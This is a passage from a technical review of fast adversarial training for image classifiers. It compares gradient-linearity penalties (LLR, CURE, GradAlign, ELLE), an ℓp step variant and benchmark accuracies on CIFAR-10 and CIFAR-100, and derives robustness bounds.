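The cosine between the gradient and its sign vector is √(PR₁/d), so a concentrated gradient is far from the FGSM direction. Call that angle θ. A setting β specifies how much smaller the angle should be, and a first-order expansion gives the q that achieves it:

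q = 1 + [cos((1 − β)θ)/cos θ − 1] / ΔH.

The entropy gap ΔH is the average of log|gᵢ| weighted by |gᵢ|, minus the unweighted average of log|gᵢ|. The table gives the formula's results for three invented gradients of CIFAR-10's dimension, with β = 0.04. Lengths and predicted gains are relative to FGSM's.

| Gradient entries | PR₁ as a share of d | p | ℓ2 length | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
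| Gaussian | 64% | 37 | 80% | 81% |
| One in ten is 10 times as large as the rest | 33% | 19 | 64% | 68% |
| One in a hundred is 100 times as large as the rest | 4% | 9 | 39% | 52% |

For a Gaussian gradient, the ℓp step is nearly the same as a plain FGSM step of 6.4/255, which has the same length and 80% of the full FGSM step's predicted gain. The ℓp step differs substantially from a shortened FGSM step only when a few coordinates dominate the gradient. The method therefore shortens the perturbation for every image, and most for images with concentrated gradients.

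A revised version of the paper tests the method inside the *FastAT Benchmark*, which trains a ResNet-18 with each method under the same protocol. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, replacing the FGSM step with the ℓp step raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.28% to 46.77%. Training took 2% longer and did not collapse on any of three seeds.

The best result, 49.62%, also requires starting the attack from a noisy image, without clipping the result back to the ball, and adding a consistency term to the training loss. This term penalises the squared change in the logits between the noisy image and the perturbed one. Training then takes 1.42 times as long as with FGSM.

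As a control, Mehouachi and Jabari trained the same recipe with the FGSM step. Training collapsed on one of three seeds, where validation accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37. The other two seeds averaged 49.34% under AutoAttack, almost the same as with the ℓp step. The ℓp step therefore helps here by making training more stable, but three seeds are weak evidence for that. If both versions were equally likely to collapse, a single collapse among the six runs would have had a 50% chance of occurring in the control.

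The control also differs from the ℓp step in both length and direction. A better control would shorten each image's FGSM perturbation to the length of its ℓp perturbation. Without that control, we can't tell whether the smoother function matters or only the shorter step.

Mehouachi and Jabari argue that collapse occurs when concentrated gradients meet the ℓ∞ constraint. They show that both participation ratios fall sharply when collapse begins. This fits their explanation, but the concentration could equally be a symptom of collapse rather than its cause. Their step has also failed once. When they used it alone on CIFAR-100 with β = 0.04, training collapsed late, after the epoch whose weights they evaluated.

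### Penalising the worst error in the ball

The bound of Qin and colleagues shows what a penalty has to control. For any δ in the ball, write the change in the loss as

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = ⟨g, δ⟩ + [ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ⟨g, δ⟩].

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and the absolute value of the bracket is the linearisation error at δ, which can't exceed its maximum over the ball, γ. Therefore

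|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |⟨g, δ⟩| + γ.

The proof's only assumption about the network is that the gradient at x exists. If both terms on the right-hand side are small, no perturbation in the ball can change the loss much.

Qin and colleagues built their local linearity regulariser (LLR) directly from this bound. Instead of the loss on perturbed images, they minimise

ℓ(x) + λγ + μ|⟨g, δ*⟩|,

where δ* is the perturbation with the largest linearisation error and λ and μ are fixed weights. They search for δ* by gradient ascent on the error. The search must start from a random point, because at δ = 0 both the error and its gradient are zero. They also replaced the ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it, because the method requires a smooth loss.

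The search takes several gradient steps, so LLR takes more computation than FGSM training. It was attractive in 2019 because it needed fewer steps than PGD training. On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR with two steps reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training with 30 steps reached 39.7%. LLR training took 7 hours, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training on the same hardware.

LLR failed with a single search step. In a CIFAR-10 comparison that penalised only γ, accuracy under the strongest attack tested was 1.6% with one step and 44.5% with two. Ordinary adversarial training gave 0% with either. Finding the worst error seems to take fewer steps than finding the worst loss, but how well a penalty on γ works still depends on how well the search finds that error. LLR also did not help at 16/255 on ImageNet, where it reached 6.1% accuracy against 6.3% for adversarial training,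 and lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 64.1% to 51.2%.

### Penalising changes in the gradient

If the loss is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere in the ball. Several methods therefore penalise differences between gradients, which avoids searching for the worst point.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues started from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the input Hessian H. This sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions z, but estimating it well would take many directions per image. Since the gradient tends to point where the loss curves most, they use only the FGSM direction, scaled to unit length. Their penalty, called CURE, is

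‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖₂², with z = sign(g)/‖sign(g)‖₂.

The penalty needs two input gradients per image, and the weight update must differentiate both with respect to the weights. It was applied for 20 epochs to networks that had already been trained normally. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, below the 43.7% reported for adversarial training. Masked gradients don't explain the robustness, because on a WideResNet an attack that uses no gradients was weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy at 44.5% rather than about 41%.

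The distance h determines what the penalty measures, and its scale is easy to get wrong. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set h to 1.5 and say that pixel values run from 0 to 255. On that scale, the second gradient is taken about 300 times closer to the image than the FGSM corner is. If pixels instead run from 0 to 1, it is taken 86% of the way to the corner. Anyone repeating the method should check which scale is meant, because a penalty that acts only very close to the image may leave the loss curved further out.

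Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned gradient alignment into a penalty, GradAlign, which they add to the FGSM training loss with a fixed weight:

1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)), with η uniform in the ball.

Here too, updating the weights requires differentiating a gradient, which takes time and memory. GradAlign takes 2.81 times as long as FGSM training in the *FastAT Benchmark*. In Huang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments with a ResNet-18, training took 183 hours with GradAlign and 43 hours with random-start FGSM. A ResNet-50 with GradAlign did not fit in their GPUs' memory.

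GradAlign can also regularise a network too strongly. In the same paper's CIFAR-10 tests, GradAlign's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 43.4% with a ResNet-18 to 39.4% with the much larger WideResNet-28-10, while that of ATAS rose from 45.4% to 48.7%.

*Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) proposes ELLE, which penalises the squared interpolation gap between two random points in the ball. This is the same gap that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured in their transformer. The penalty needs only three loss values and no input gradients, so the weights can be updated with an ordinary backward pass. Training takes 1.47 times as long as with FGSM.

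These penalties measure the loss in different places. LLR uses the worst point its search can find, CURE uses points along the attack direction, and GradAlign and ELLE use random points. The invented losses from earlier show how much the location can matter. Loss A curves upwards and loss C curves downwards, both only along the FGSM direction, while loss B curves slightly in every direction. The values below follow from the definitions.

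| | Loss A | Loss B | Loss C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst error in the ball, γ | 3.02 | 0.30 | 6.05 |
| Gradient change measured by CURE, divided by h | 2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| GradAlign penalty | below 0.0001 | 0.53 | below 0.0001 |
| ELLE penalty | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

For these losses, CURE's measure is exactly proportional to the worst error. GradAlign and ELLE, which test random points, penalise only loss B, which has the smallest error. In real networks, the distortion that accompanies a collapse usually also appears at random points, which is why GradAlign works in practice. But neither penalty prevents a network from bending the loss only along the attack direction.

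### Using the second-order term

*SORA* (2026) approximates how the gradient's direction changes in input space. It estimates the misalignment after a step of size α as (α²/2)‖h⊥‖², where h⊥ measures how fast the gradient turns along the step. To keep this estimate within a tolerance τ, α must be at most √(2τ)/‖h⊥‖.

For a fixed Hessian, h⊥ is inversely proportional to the gradient's length, so this formula allows a longer step when the gradient is longer, while ATAS shortens the step. The two rules agree only if curvature grows faster than the gradient. This happens inside a linear piece when the scores become steeper, because the gradient grows in proportion to the steepness and the Hessian in proportion to the steepness squared. The rules disagree when the gradient is long only because the network's confidence is low.

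Like GradAlign, *SORA*'s quantity misses errors that change only the gradient's length. Its remedy is the varied step size described earlier.

You and Lee's quadratic bound concerns output space instead. If a perturbation changes the logits z by Δz, p is the vector of predicted probabilities at the original image and y marks the correct class, then

L(z + Δz) ≤ L(z) + ⟨p − y, Δz⟩ + ¼‖Δz‖₂².

They minimise the right-hand side instead of the loss on the perturbed image. This adds a forward pass, because it also requires the logits at the original image. For the logistic classifier from earlier, where FGSM lowers the margin by 1.387, the linear approximation gives a rise in loss of 0.165. The true rise is 0.306, and the upper bound is 0.406.

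The bound affects training through its last term, which pushes the network to give similar logits for the original and perturbed images. It does not improve the attack. The consistency term that Mehouachi and Jabari add to the ℓp step has almost the same form. On CIFAR-10, its weight of 10 is divided by the ten classes, so the term is exactly ‖Δz‖₂², with four times the coefficient in the bound. The main difference is that their term measures the change in logits from the noisy image rather than the original. You and Lee's gains were smaller at larger budgets, where they are needed most.

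### Accuracy and cost on one benchmark

The papers above use different networks, schedules and attacks, so their accuracies can't be ranked against each other. The *FastAT Benchmark* tests some of the methods under a single protocol. The table combines the benchmark's published results at 8/255 with those that Mehouachi and Jabari obtained using its code. Accuracies are percentages under AutoAttack, with standard deviations over three seeds.

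| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Time relative to FGSM, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 1.00 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 1.47 |
| ℓp step | 46.77 ± 0.14 | 24.27 ± 0.57 | 1.02 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 0.97 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 2.81 |
| FGSM, noisy start and consistency term | 45.96 ± 5.85 | not tested | 1.40 |
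| ℓp step, noisy start and consistency term | 49.62 ± 0.18 | 26.40 ± 0.11 | 1.42 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 3.52 |

FGSM's accuracy is above zero because the protocol keeps the weights from the epoch with the best validation accuracy, which can come before a collapse. The table is therefore a poor guide to how often each method collapses.

On CIFAR-10, penalising gradient misalignment (GradAlign) does better than adding noise (N-FGSM) by less than the spread between seeds. GradAlign takes almost three times as long as N-FGSM, whose noise requires no extra compute. The ℓp step alone scores slightly below both. Adding the noisy start and the consistency term gives the largest further gain and brings the ℓp step within a point of PGD training on both datasets.

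ELLE's standard deviation of 25 points suggests that one of its three runs failed. If the other two networks scored alike, the published means and standard deviations imply that those two reached about 47% under AutoAttack and the third about 3%. The same calculation for ten-step PGD gives the third network about 47%, so it would have looked robust to the PGD attack that the protocol uses to choose the weights. A penalty at random points could miss this kind of failure, although we can't tell from the averages alone what caused it.

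Rankings can also change between datasets. NuAT, from 2021, is the most accurate single-step method in the benchmark on CIFAR-10, at 50.10%, but reaches only 14.41% on CIFAR-100. The benchmark does not include ATAS, CURE or LLR, so how they would rank is unknown.

### A linear loss can still be steep

A low linearisation error does not by itself make a network robust. Suppose the loss at an image is 0.6, so the correct class has a probability of 55%, and the loss is exactly linear throughout the ball with ε‖g‖₁ = 0.5. All the linearity penalties above are zero. But because the loss is linear, a single FGSM step finds the best attack in the ball, which raises the loss to 1.1 and lowers the probability to 33%. With two classes, the network now gives the wrong answer.

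Training must control the gradient term in Qin and colleagues' bound as well as γ. LLR does this explicitly, through the term with weight μ. GradAlign and ELLE rely on the adversarial loss they are used with to control the gradient. When the loss is linear, the FGSM example has the highest loss in the ball, exactly ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁, so lowering that loss through adversarial training also limits the gradient.

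How steep a nearly linear loss can be also has a limit, because cross-entropy is never negative. At the corner opposite the FGSM corner, the loss is at most ℓ(x) − ε‖g‖₁ + γ. This can't be below zero, so

ε‖g‖₁ ≤ ℓ(x) + γ.

Substituting this into the bound shows that the loss anywhere in the ball is at most 2ℓ(x) + 2γ. A network chooses the correct class if it gives that class a probability above one half, which means a loss below 0.693. So if ℓ(x) + γ is below 0.347, no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction. This argument is worked out here from the definitions. It implies that the steep linear loss is a problem only for images on which the network's ordinary loss is already fairly high.

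Qin and colleagues also reach a similar conclusion, using a quadratic approximation of the cross-entropy. They show that |⟨g, δ⟩| is at most √(2γ/p_y), apart from the approximation's error, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. In principle, penalising γ alone should then be enough. In their experiments it was nearly enough on CIFAR-10, where adding the gradient term raised accuracy from 49.4% to 51.1%, but on ImageNet the term raised accuracy from 41.3% to 47.0%. The larger gain on ImageNet would make sense if more of its images have a high loss, as one would expect with a thousand classes.

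A short gradient is not sufficient either, because the loss can be flat at the image and rise sharply further out. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues quantify this for a quadratic loss whose largest curvature is ν. If the loss must rise by c to change the prediction, the ℓ2 length of the smallest successful perturbation is at least

(‖g‖₂/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1).

For example, take c = 1. With a gradient of length 1 and almost no curvature, an attacker needs a perturbation of length about 1. Raising the curvature to 4 lowers the guaranteed minimum length to 0.5. If the curvature stays at 4, shrinking the gradient to almost nothing raises that minimum only to 0.71.
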